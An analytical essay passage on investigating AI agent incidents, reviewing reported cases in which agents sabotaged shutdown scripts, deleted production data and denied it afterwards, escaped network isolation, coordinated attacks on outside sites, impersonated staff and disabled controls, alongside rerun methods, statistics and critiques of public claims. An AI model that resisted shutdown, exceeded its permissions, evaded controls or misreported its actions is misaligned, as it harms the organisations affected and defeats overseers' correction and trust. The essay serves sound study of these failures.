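Rao starts from the style of the transcripts, which read like adventure stories, with breakthroughs, teams and sacrifices. Model output tends to follow familiar patterns of human writing, so this style is poor evidence of what was happening inside the model. He accepts that the "OH MY GOD!" passage shows the model representing the discovery in the language of excitement, but not that it shows a feeling of excitement.

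However, he also thinks an agent's narration can affect what it does. Once an agent has written a sentence, it works from that sentence, and other agents may read it on the board. He proposes testing this by changing the narration, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and checking whether the agent opens different files or uses different tools. If replacing the narration with "working on it" doesn't change what the agent does, the narration wasn't affecting its actions.

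A narrative can pass this test and still be false. Rao's example is a robot in Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", which runs a power station perfectly because it believes it is serving a god. In a real case, the July agents organised several days of work around a theory of the scorer that was wrong. Investigators therefore need to ask separately whether a passage influenced the agent and whether it was true.

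In the "GO" episode, the word "authorization" may have mattered less than the practical information in the message. From a "go" with a deadline, an agent also learns that others are ready to act and when. It is therefore less clear than Rao suggests that the episode is powerful evidence that narrative changed behaviour. He bases that claim on the agent's external options not having changed.

Rao thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. That seems right, because their tasks gave them the goal of passing, although OpenAI had ruled out the methods they chose.

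Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, objected to descriptions that imply experience in Dwarkesh Patel's post "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". Haldar notes that the post calls the agents "giddy with excitement" and says that some "sacrificed themselves". In his wider work, Seth argues that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together because they do in humans, and that fluent language makes this expectation especially hard to resist. A system can be very good at solving problems without feeling anything. Seth also thinks that consciousness may depend on features of living bodies that today's computers lack, though that view is much more contested.

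Bayes' rule supports his objection. A model trained on human writing will often produce "OH MY GOD!" after a discovery whether or not it feels anything, so the exclamation is no evidence either way.

The word "sacrifice" can also overstate what an agent gave up. Several agents in risky experiments believed that they were poisoned and would fail anyway. One with a large budget left wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By its own estimate, it was giving up very little. An agent with a clean record and a good chance of passing would have been a better test of whether agents put the group first. A more accurate description is that the agent spent its remaining budget on an experiment that could benefit only others. This wording also avoids implying anything about what the agent experienced.

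### Predicting behaviour without claims about experience

Seth's objection does not rule out describing agents in terms of goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can treat a system as if it has beliefs and desires whenever this helps predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. A chess player who assumes that a computer wants to protect its queen will anticipate many of its moves, and need not suppose that losing the queen would upset it. On this view, "the agents wanted to look honest to a scorer" is acceptable if it predicts the agents' behaviour better than simpler descriptions do.

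Attributing this goal to the July agents correctly predicts some of their behaviour. Agents with this goal should avoid seeing their flags too early, and several did. For risky experiments, they should prefer to recruit agents that had already seen their own flags. One recruiter made this argument to a reluctant agent, telling it that it was poisoned and had no score to lose. The claim that agents take whatever route weak security leaves open correctly predicts that they would look for credentials. But neither that claim nor a habit of probing the environment when blocked predicts that an agent would refuse to look at a flag it could easily have.

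The goal description also implies that agents that expected a model to read their transcripts would try to hide their written plans from it, but METR's sweep found no evidence that they did. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training that scorers ignore the chain of thought. That would make the goal description consistent with the sweep, but it attributes another belief to the agents, which needs its own evidence. The natural place to look is the passages in which agents planned their tampering, since an agent that held this belief might have mentioned it there.

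## Rerunning the incident to test the explanation

A transcript records what an agent did and in what order, but it seldom shows which earlier events the later ones depended on. The July agents that attacked Hugging Face had usually got stuck on an impossible task, kept running for a long time and read other agents' messages. These conditions occurred together because a stuck agent had more reason to look around and more time to find the message board. METR's transcripts can't show how much each condition contributed, because nearly all come from agents that had found the board.

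Investigators can separate possible causes by rerunning the incident twice, once as it happened and once, as a control, with a single suspected cause removed. Suppose OpenAI reran its hacking test offline, gave some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and let only some of each group reach a message board. Attack rates across the four groups would differ depending on whether the impossible tasks, the message board or both led agents to attack.

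| Condition | If blocked tasks were the cause | If other agents' messages were the cause | If the model does this anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task, board | High | High | High |
| Impossible task, no board | High | Low | High |
| Solvable task, board | Low | High | High |
| Solvable task, no board | Low | Low | High |

Agents might also attack only when they are both stuck and in contact with others. The attack rate would then be high in the top row and low everywhere else. A team that only removed the board would blame the messages, and a team that only repaired the tasks would blame the tasks. Running all four conditions would show that the attacks depend on both.

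### Designing the rerun

Investigators first have to recreate the original setting offline. They need the exact instructions, model version, harness, time budget, tools and permissions, plus a stand-in for every outside service the agent used. If they leave out something that mattered, such as a very large time budget, the behaviour may not recur and they may wrongly conclude that the original account was false.

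Investigators should define the outcome they are counting before the first run. For the July incident, it could be "the agent sends the stand-in Hugging Face server a credential that nobody gave it".

The control should then differ in only one factor, which can be hard to arrange. OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with its production set-up, but both the harness and the instructions were different, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. Even adding a warning to a prompt changes its length as well as its content. A third condition, with a neutral note of the same length in place of the warning, separates the two effects.

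Each condition needs many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same input. A program should determine the outcome from the final state of the environment, such as the files, the database and the network log, rather than from the agent's own account, which is less reliable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a large set of rebuilt incidents. When agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm, they omitted or denied it in their final message in 77 of 136 sessions. Agents running on the smaller GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

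The scoring program needs a test as well. Wang and colleagues ran a deliberately reckless script through both conditions before testing any model. The script had to trigger the harm check in the incident condition and never in the control. If the script can't cause harm in the incident condition, no model can either, and finding zero harm in the models' runs would be meaningless.

### The shutdown dispute of 2025

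An argument about whether AI models resist being switched off shows how much a rerun with clearer instructions can settle. It began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would make its computer shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs.

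Palisade then told the models in advance to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it some of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction. Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, because a model that lets itself be shut down can't finish its problems. So Palisade tried clearer wording, which reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

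In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment, varied the instructions further, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
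| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown request sent only after the problems were finished | 100% |

They also tried their clearest wording on o3 and o4-mini and found no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. With no cases in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below about 0.4%, and with none in 500 it is probably below 0.8%.

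The 7% in the top row and Palisade's results for Gemini measure different things. Palisade counted successful sabotage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem, which would have triggered the shutdown. Most of the other 93% of runs weren't sabotage, and the model often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the script. A reader who compared the two figures directly would conclude that Gemini resisted shutdown more often than o3, which neither team found.

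The prompt revision that raised the rate from 84% to 100% also changed more than the order of priority. The DeepMind researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently because it took this as the way to accept a shutdown. Their revised prompt told it to keep asking for problems, which may account for some of the increase. The larger increase, from 7% to 84%, came from telling the model about the shutdown in advance and ordering it to comply.

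Some of the models may have treated the shutdown as a puzzle. A model judge reviewed the runs in which Gemini did not comply immediately. It found text about whether the message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs without an advance warning and 89% of the runs with one. These runs are therefore doubtful evidence of what a model would do in a real shutdown.

Palisade had tested more directly whether survival mattered to models by telling them that if the machine shut down they would "never run again". Sabotage rose substantially in all the models it tested this way, though Palisade thought they had probably recognised the scenario as fictional. The DeepMind result suggests otherwise, since being wiped and replaced made no difference to Gemini once the instructions were clear. A reader of Palisade's post got a similar result by describing the task as a game in which the model scores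 points for letting itself be shut down. o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini did so once. When the reader added a line close to "you will never run again", the models avoided shutdown in at most 2% of runs. The reader had adjusted the prompt using o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 is the fairest test of the prompt.

Palisade replied that its main explanation had always been a drive to complete the task, and that Nanda agreed. It also reported that the DeepMind wording did not bring sabotage to zero in every model. The DeepMind team had already found that, even in its own environment, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the DeepMind prompts. So small differences in wording changed the results for both teams.

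The reruns show that instructions and the conflict with the task had a very large effect, and that the original 79% can be explained without a survival instinct. They don't rule out a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. A commenter on the DeepMind post went further, arguing that a model may work out that staying on helps it reach almost any goal and still put an explicit order first. Such a model would also comply 100% of the time, so the experiment can't distinguish it from one that never reasons this way. A test would help if the model's goal came from training and the instructions didn't specify whether to allow shutdown.

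The dispute also provides little evidence about models in general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that most of Palisade's later results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Palisade concluded that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations and that this can be hard to eliminate, which is more limited than many retellings of its conclusion.

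### Rebuilding 96 reported incidents

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University started from incidents already described in news stories and company reports, whereas Palisade designed its own scenario. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to collect reports and build an offline version of each incident, along with a matched control that lacks only the alleged cause. An agent from a different developer reviews each build.

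To recreate the Replit deletion, the researchers built a code repository under a code freeze and asked an agent to fix a bug. The repository's tests used the production database and wiped it when they ran. In the control, the same tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the production records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. This supports the view that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss, but it doesn't show whether Replit's agent knew about the freeze when it acted, or lied afterwards. Deletion rates also differed between models. In the paper's direct comparison with commercial products, GPT-5.6-sol caused the deletion in none of three runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. When the researchers ran the same two models in their developers' commercial coding products, neither deleted anything in three runs, and both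 asked for permission.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 96 of its 108 replications (89%). The replications covered 96 incidents, but the matching number is a coincidence and does not mean that every incident was reproduced.

| Outcome | Replications | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five current models caused the harm in the original build | 57 | 53% |
| Only older or weaker models caused it | 23 | 21% |
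| A model caused it after the researchers adjusted the build | 16 | 15% |
| No model caused it | 12 | 11% |

The 53% is a better measure of whether current models still make these mistakes. Wang and colleagues retried only the failed replications, making changes until a model caused the harm or no permissible change was left. That procedure can only raise the success rate, though it is still a reasonable way to find out whether an incident was possible. Some changes restored a real feature of the product that the report had omitted, such as an interface that automatically loads images and can leak data that way. The controls received the same changes.

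An incident also counts as "reproduced" if only one run is harmful. Five models with three runs each make 15 attempts, so a mistake that happens 5% of the time has a 54% chance of turning up at least once. The paper's stricter test requires harm to be significantly more common than in the control. By that test, 32 of the 108 replications (30%) support the cause named in the report. Five of those 32 have controls that differ in more than the suspected cause. In two others, any email the agent sent counted as harm, because the mail server secretly copied everything. Excluding these seven leaves about 25 replications that support the reported cause.

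The pooled comparison is much more convincing. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and at most 1% of control runs. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 64 of 357 incident runs and one of 549 control runs. The researchers repeated 15 of the replications 30 times each with this model, and every one had the same result as before on whether harm occurred. Even though single replications have faults, the hazards in them clearly affect whether the models cause harm.

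A failed replication is weak evidence against a report. If 15 runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without access to the first versions, the overall rates of harm were similar, but the results matched for only six of the 11. The result for a single incident can therefore depend on which model rebuilt it. Three of the 12 incidents that never reproduced were escapes from test environments, which required a step that the task gave the agent no reason to take.

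### What the root-cause counts show

Wang and colleagues also assigned one root cause to each of 199 incidents. The most common, with 82 incidents (41%), was untrusted instructions, where an agent obeys text planted in a web page, email or other outside source. But researchers staged most of those attacks as demonstrations. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two involved planted instructions. The most common causes in this group were acting on the wrong target (23) and having authority that nobody checked (21). An agent going beyond its goal, the closest category to the popular idea of a rogue agent, accounted for ten.

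These counts come from the reports, not the reruns. Two models chose the labels from summaries, a third settled disagreements, and the rules allowed only one cause per incident. When a third model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier answers, it chose the same root cause for 55 of them. The catalogue also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and published. The label "wrong target" describes what the agent acted on, and the reason may still be a vague task, a careless model or both.

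The study's evidence about causes is better where the researchers reran the decision. They took 208 sessions that ended in harm, cut each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step five more times. They then repeated this with one edit to the text. Rao proposed a similar test for an agent's narration, but the edits here changed the task, the warnings or the instructions.

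In 118 of the 208 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more, and a neutral note did not. Removing the request or pressure for the harmful step did so in 63 of these sessions. In 53, a warning worked wherever the researchers placed it, which suggests that the agent had not recognised the hazard. Of the other 90 sessions, 42 were cases where the agent went ahead even with a warning immediately before the step, 14 were rare slips, and 34 fit none of these groups. More than half of the 118 sessions had several causes, so a catalogue that allows one root cause per incident will often omit a cause whose removal would have prevented the incident.

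Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. The five models came from different companies but mostly failed in the same places. This is a reason to be careful with claims that a particular model tends to delete data or break out. However, the researchers chose settings that had already produced an incident, and a different selection might reveal larger differences between models.

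### A rerun of the first step of the July incident

Wang and colleagues also tried to rerun part of the July incident. They left out the escape and the attack, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems, and tested whether agents would start using a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 agents on an offline network, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than the models involved in July. Half the agents could not finish their task because they lacked a decryption key. A configuration file listed the board, and no rule prohibited messages.

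Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it, the first about a minute after the run began. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the file listed a read-only copy of the board instead, and none of 70 agents posted. Across all the runs, none of the 233 agents that had their key opened the board.

This experiment is the nearest thing to a control for the July incident published outside OpenAI, and it supports the idea that agents look for each other when their own task is blocked. But the stuck agents had read a note saying that their key had gone to another agent by mistake. That gave them an obvious reason to contact other agents, and the published accounts of July mention no such note. In a better test, the agents would learn only that the task had failed.

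The paper also concludes that a rule against messaging did not work, because 39 of 50 stuck agents posted despite it. This shows that such a rule can fail. The rate was 78%, compared with 31% in the run without the rule. The rule may not have caused the increase, because the run with it also had a different number of agents (100) and an extra sentence about scoring.

### An impossible task and an order never to stop

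Trajectory Labs' October 2026 experiment, in which agents attacked Epoch AI's website, was closer to the July incident in scale and in what the agents did. The researchers asked agents for the official answers to ten mathematics problems that did not exist, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. They repeatedly ordered the agents never to stop or give up. Trajectory says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

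After the first attack, on 20 October, Trajectory moved the test to a local copy of the site. Three days later it found that some agents had recognised the copy, looked up the real site's address and connected to that instead. When the researchers blocked the address, one agent found another. When they blocked direct connections, an agent retrieved public pages through an outside web-reading service. AndreyEx reports that the agents also posted messages to each other in a shared software cache, where one described a way past the security of a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site and another used it to obtain credentials.

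Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, and the agents again reached its live systems and impersonated staff. Trajectory then cut off internet access completely and added a fake control that appeared to block the connection. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, agents disabled the control in all three completed runs. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory suspended the tests on 2 November.

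Trajectory changed the network, but the press accounts describe no control group of agents that had a solvable task or permission to stop. The experiment therefore can't show whether the behaviour came from the model, the impossible task, the order or some combination. The behaviour occurred in all three runs, but with so few runs, the 95% interval for the underlying rate goes down to 44%.

ITHome's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Trajectory stresses it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. The order to "never stop" explains why an agent keeps trying, but not why it pretends to be an Epoch employee. An agent could have obeyed by searching public pages indefinitely, so its choice of method is some evidence of a disposition to use such methods, at least under this kind of pressure. But the order also ruled out the obvious honest response, which was to report that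 the problems did not exist and finish. We therefore can't tell from these logs whether an agent would have done that if allowed or would have attacked anyway.

The pressure could easily account for much of the result. In the ROGUE-AI replications that models had failed most often, GPT-5.6-sol and the other models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. Removing the pressure reduced GPT-5.6-sol's rate to 16%. The reduction was smaller for models from other companies, so the effect on Gemini 4 Argon needs a separate test. Trajectory could run four groups of agents, giving each group either solvable or impossible problems and either the original order or "tell us if you can't do it". If agents with impossible problems and permission to stop still impersonated staff, the order would no longer be a good explanation.

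The share of agents that probed the live site is also unclear. AndreyEx reports that about 40 did, while Punto Informatico reports that the researchers used 80. If all 80 ran on 20 October, the share was about half, but the 80 may include agents from later tests.

The message board was the same kind of workaround that the July agents used. If Trajectory identified the model correctly, these agents came from another developer. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, gives that model's knowledge cutoff as March 2026, so its training data should not have included accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. But these agents had internet access and could have read about the July agents during the test. Their transcripts should show whether any of them did.

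### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends mostly on how large a difference the investigators want to detect. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two attack rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² runs. If the incident condition produces an attack in 30% of runs and the control in 10%, that is about 60 runs per condition. Distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 290. Three runs per condition, as in a single ROGUE-AI replication with one model, are enough to find a common failure but not to compare rates. A behaviour that occurs in 30% of runs has a 34% chance of not appearing in any of the three.

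Rare events need many more. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens once in 700 runs, investigators need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/700) ≈ 2,100 runs

If a behaviour occurs in one in 700 runs, investigators who rerun the incident 700 times have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that a safeguard had halved that rate, to one in 1,400, would take about 33,000 runs with the safeguard and another 33,000 without it. OpenAI runs tests of that size, but outside researchers rarely can. They could instead start runs shortly before the harmful step, where the behaviour is more common, but the rate they measured would apply only to agents that had already reached that point, not to ordinary runs.

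These figures assume independent runs. The statistical test in the message-board experiment counted each of its 70 agents as a separate case, although they could read each other's posts and one early post might have prompted the rest. If each whole group counts as one case, 60 runs in each of two conditions, with 1,000 agents per run, would require 120,000 agents.

Testing many explanations also produces false discoveries. If investigators remove ten factors one at a time and none of them matters, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues corrected for this. A team that doesn't should check its one positive result with a fresh set of runs.

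### What a rerun of July could not recover

The main obstacle to rerunning the July incident is that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that most of the attacking agents ran on. Encryption implies that OpenAI kept a copy, and the company could presumably restore it for a supervised offline test. Until it does, outsiders have to use a substitute.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the natural choice because the other attackers ran on it. If Sol often joined such attacks when given impossible tasks but rarely when given solvable ones, that would suggest the tasks mattered in July too. If it never attacked, the result would be hard to interpret, since the research model might have been different. A provider's safety filters can also interfere with the test. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a filter returned empty replies to the incident version of 30 of the 108 replications,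 and the model's 12% harm rate comes from only 63 of the others.

A group of agents is hard to restage even with the right model, because one early message can change what the whole group does. OpenAI could partly avoid this problem by loading its saved copy of the board into an offline system, as it stood at a chosen moment on 11 July. It could then add new agents one at a time, giving some the original board and others a version without the calls to attack Hugging Face. Each agent would be an independent run, and 60 agents per version would be affordable. This would measure how a newcomer responds to an attack in progress, but not how likely a group is to start one.

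A model may also notice that the incident is staged, as some of Trajectory's agents did with the copied website. Zvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, with unclear effects on its behaviour. A rerun of the July incident should preserve some awareness of a test, because the original agents knew they were in one, but the stand-in for Hugging Face has to be convincing. If agents attack it because they think it is part of the exercise, their conduct is weak evidence of whether they would attack a company they believed was real. Investigators can check the transcripts for signs of this suspicion and report the rate of misbehaviour with and without those runs, but an agent can be suspicious without writing it down.

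## Judging a published report

Most readers will never see an incident's logs or be able to rerun it. But they can often find out who chose the investigators' questions, who supplied the data, who could remove text from the report, who paid for the investigation, and what the investigators did not examine. The answers help a reader work out which claims the company under investigation could have influenced and which questions the investigators could not answer, though they don't settle whether the report is right.

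### The terms of the METR–Redwood investigation

METR published most of the terms it had agreed with OpenAI.

| What to check | What METR disclosed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven | Claims about causes outside the agents |
| Who chose the dates | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July | Claims about what came before or after |
| Who supplied the data | OpenAI, partly at METR's request | Claims that something never happened |
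| Who could redact | OpenAI, for anything not already public | Rates, and comparisons with other models |
| Who paid | METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of model credits | Little, since METR spent the credits on the analysis |
| What the investigators left out | Safeguards, the extent of the breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes | Claims about who was responsible |

The seven questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a sensible one, and METR's answer, that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat, is useful for preventing a repeat. But METR had no matching question about OpenAI's sandbox. The questions also omitted three topics that METR had earlier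 said such an investigation could cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

OpenAI ended METR's study period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That cutoff makes sense for a study of the attack, but it excludes the following week. Between 13 and 19 July, according to a passage from OpenAI's report quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster". For someone worried about AI agents taking control of an AI company's computers, that week may matter more than the attack. METR's scope also excluded checking whether agents had used the message board to attack companies other than Hugging Face.

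Higgins fairly objects that nobody independent examined the safeguards, but his advice to take METR's conclusions "with a grain of salt" is too broad. Inspecting the sandbox would not have made METR's estimate of 700 attackers any better or worse. Without an independent examination, though, readers can't conclude how much of the blame belongs to the agents' behaviour and how much to OpenAI's engineering. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly argues that an incident summary written as a story about what a model did presents the model as the main cause. The company may then retrain the model and leave its faulty container settings unchanged.

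METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. A redaction can still be important to a reader with a different question. METR notes a redaction beside its figure for the number of agents launched, which readers need to calculate an attack rate. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, which would help readers judge whether to expect the same behaviour from other models.

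OpenAI also sent four rounds of feedback, redactions or edits on the drafts between 2 and 24 August, and METR changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Readers can't tell what the report emphasised before those changes. Publishing the first complete draft as well, with only confidential details removed, would let them compare it with the final version.

METR also admits in a footnote that it was aware its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. This pressure would mostly soften criticism of OpenAI, so the remaining criticism, such as the finding that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, deserves some extra weight, and METR's praise of OpenAI as "very forthcoming"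 deserves less. But if Higgins is right that AI companies benefit from stories about how powerful their models are, OpenAI would have had little reason to tone down the descriptions of what its agents achieved.

Peter Wildeford, who was alarmed by the agents' behaviour, criticised the investigation's terms for preventing real independence. He is right by a strict standard, because a fully independent investigator would choose the questions, collect the data directly and publish without asking the company. "Outside investigation" is therefore more accurate than METR's phrase, "independent investigation".

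METR says it accepted because it wants companies to share information about serious incidents voluntarily and thinks outsiders should be involved early. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much detail. If METR had refused, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents wrote and thought.

The terms also let METR publish the limits of its data, which may have helped it get better data. On 3 August METR asked for broader data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts because collecting more would take time. METR's next draft warned that the transcripts were incomplete. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed this and invited METR back to study a much fuller set. METR doesn't say why OpenAI changed its mind.

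### How much companies usually disclose

Most incident reports contain far less information. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The incidents date from July 2025 to September 2026. Only 12% of the disclosures (about seven) named the exact model and version, and 24% (about 14) fully explained the root cause. The median delay between the first action in an incident and its disclosure was 70 days.

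SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) reports that Manifold, a start-up, has launched software for mapping how agent components interact. As a vendor, Manifold benefits if customers believe they can't rely on AI companies to tell them what went wrong. That is a reason to want the underlying data, but IT Brew gives the percentages without the list of incidents or a definition of "fully" disclosed. Enkrypt AI, another vendor, gives each incident in its *Agent Incident Registry* a permanent identifier and lets users download the records, so a sceptic can recount them. Enkrypt AI warns that the registry has no base rates, so, like Manifold's ledger, it can't show how often agents misbehave.

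The 12% depends heavily on the definition. The July attack is probably the best documented of these incidents, yet it might fail Manifold's test. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public knows the main attacking model only as a "highly-persistent internal model". A reader can accept that an attack happened without knowing the exact version, but needs it to find out whether a product they use has the same tendency.

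The 70-day figure depends on what counts as the first action. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, ten days after the break-in but 56 days after its staff noticed forbidden message-board activity in May. The median is also probably too low, because a ledger of public incidents leaves out those that companies have not yet disclosed. For example, a September incident could appear in a list compiled on 30 October only if somebody disclosed it within two months.

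Faster disclosure can also lead to more mistakes. For weeks, Platformer's columnist repeated OpenAI's early claim that the agents were trying to get the test answers, and corrected it only after METR published.

One solution is to report in stages. In August, technology companies drafted rules for an incident-reporting body called SAFE, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company could report what its agents did before finding out why. Members would also have to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls and permissions. The list should also include messages between agents, which METR used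 to work out how much of the July record it was missing.

### Five public statements about July

Retellings often change a claim, so it is best to start with the speaker's own words.

**Agents "selected a leader" and had "kamikaze agents" (Ted Lieu).** Higgins quotes a post in which Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, says that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Of these three claims about actions, the attack is established, "selected a leader" is unsupported, and "kamikaze" is misleading. PHASEONE, the main coordinator, took over from the agent that founded the message board, and METR doesn't describe the group choosing it. PHASEONE did not lead the attack on Hugging Face either, for which METR identified eleven important coordinators. "Kamikaze" has some basis, because on 9 July one agent urged another to try something that could crash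 it permanently. The second agent agreed, announced the test and never reported back, and its transcript ends there. But METR's examples of such risks come from experiments on the tests and the agents' own machines, not from the break-in.

Lieu's wording matters because he is also trying to change the law. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz quotes him introducing an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", and Lieu gives the July attack as his example. The agents did get past OpenAI's network controls, but OpenAI itself had switched off the filters that block hacking.

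**Agents formed "civilizations" (Dwarkesh Patel).** The word comes from the title of Patel's post. He writes more concretely, in a passage quoted in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026), that the agents "had organized a sprawling project to reverse-engineer their scorer", and METR's evidence supports this. Calling it a "civilization" is a claim about its significance. In favour of the word, some of the agents' customs spread and outlasted the agents that started them. One agent created an inbox on the message board and asked others to reply there, and the practice caught on. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages. Against it, the July board was less than two weeks old when OpenAI copied it, nearly all the agents ran on one model, and most of their joint work served to pass a test. The claim that agents developed shared customs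 and passed them on is well supported, but "civilization" is a metaphor that could not be confirmed from any log.

Patel also described the last of these civilizations as "taking over part of OpenAI itself", which Higgins calls "preposterous". Patel's claim has better support than the civilization metaphor, because OpenAI says agents gained full administrator access to one of its clusters. The public doesn't know what they did with it. Platformer quotes Patel as saying that the evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI, but that he doubts they did.

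Higgins describes "agents coordinating with each other as they were instructed to do", which would mean that they broke no rule. But OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, and METR reports no task instruction to cooperate. One researcher told METR that training to collaborate in certain cases could explain the behaviour, but investigating this was outside METR's scope. The agents also gave each other orders. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, a model tagged 25 as acting partly on an assignment or a division of labour. Higgins adds that the agents were following directives to leave a trail that engineers could follow, but METR found many of the messages very hard to understand. The evidence contradicts Higgins's statement as a claim about OpenAI's instructions, though training and orders from other agents may both have contributed to the coordination.

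**Agents were not restricted from what they did (Higgins).** The phrase "unexpected—but not restricted" comes from Higgins' September article about later incidents at government websites. About July, he wrote that the agents "were not properly restricted", and he accepts that some restrictions were in place. His claim concerns both rules and technical controls. The task instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes controls that a company asserts but never enforces from controls that it enforces but an agent breaks. Both kinds of failure occurred in July. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents apart, but METR understands that Artifactory was not designed to isolate its users. OpenAI also cut off direct internet access, and the agents broke through that barrier. The claim that the agents were "not properly restricted" in July is therefore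 well supported, but it would be false to say that they were "not restricted" then.

**The incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover (Ajeya Cotra).** Cotra wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", with agents taking over the AI company first. The 50% is the distance covered towards a takeover, starting from the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier, not the probability of one. Platformer's longer quotation describes three steps, one of which is her six-month forecast of agents able to run a hidden deployment. Agents would also need the motive, which another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could supply, and the deployment would then have to spiral into a takeover. If each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. The scale of the cooperation and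 the access to OpenAI's cluster support her concern. But the agents were mainly trying to pass a test and seldom tried to deceive people, and METR did not examine whether they would have done anything worse. Her claim about the incident's significance is an informed personal forecast that the logs can't confirm or refute. Cotra says on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her opinions are not those of her employer or fellow investigators, so it would be wrong to cite the 50% as a METR finding.

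### A checklist for readers

1. **Level.** Is the claim about an event, an action, a broken rule, knowledge, a motive, a disposition or wider significance? Check that the evidence is for the same level.
2. **Original words.** Find the speaker's full sentence and check which incident it was about.
3. **Scope.** Who chose the questions and dates? Look at what happened just outside them.
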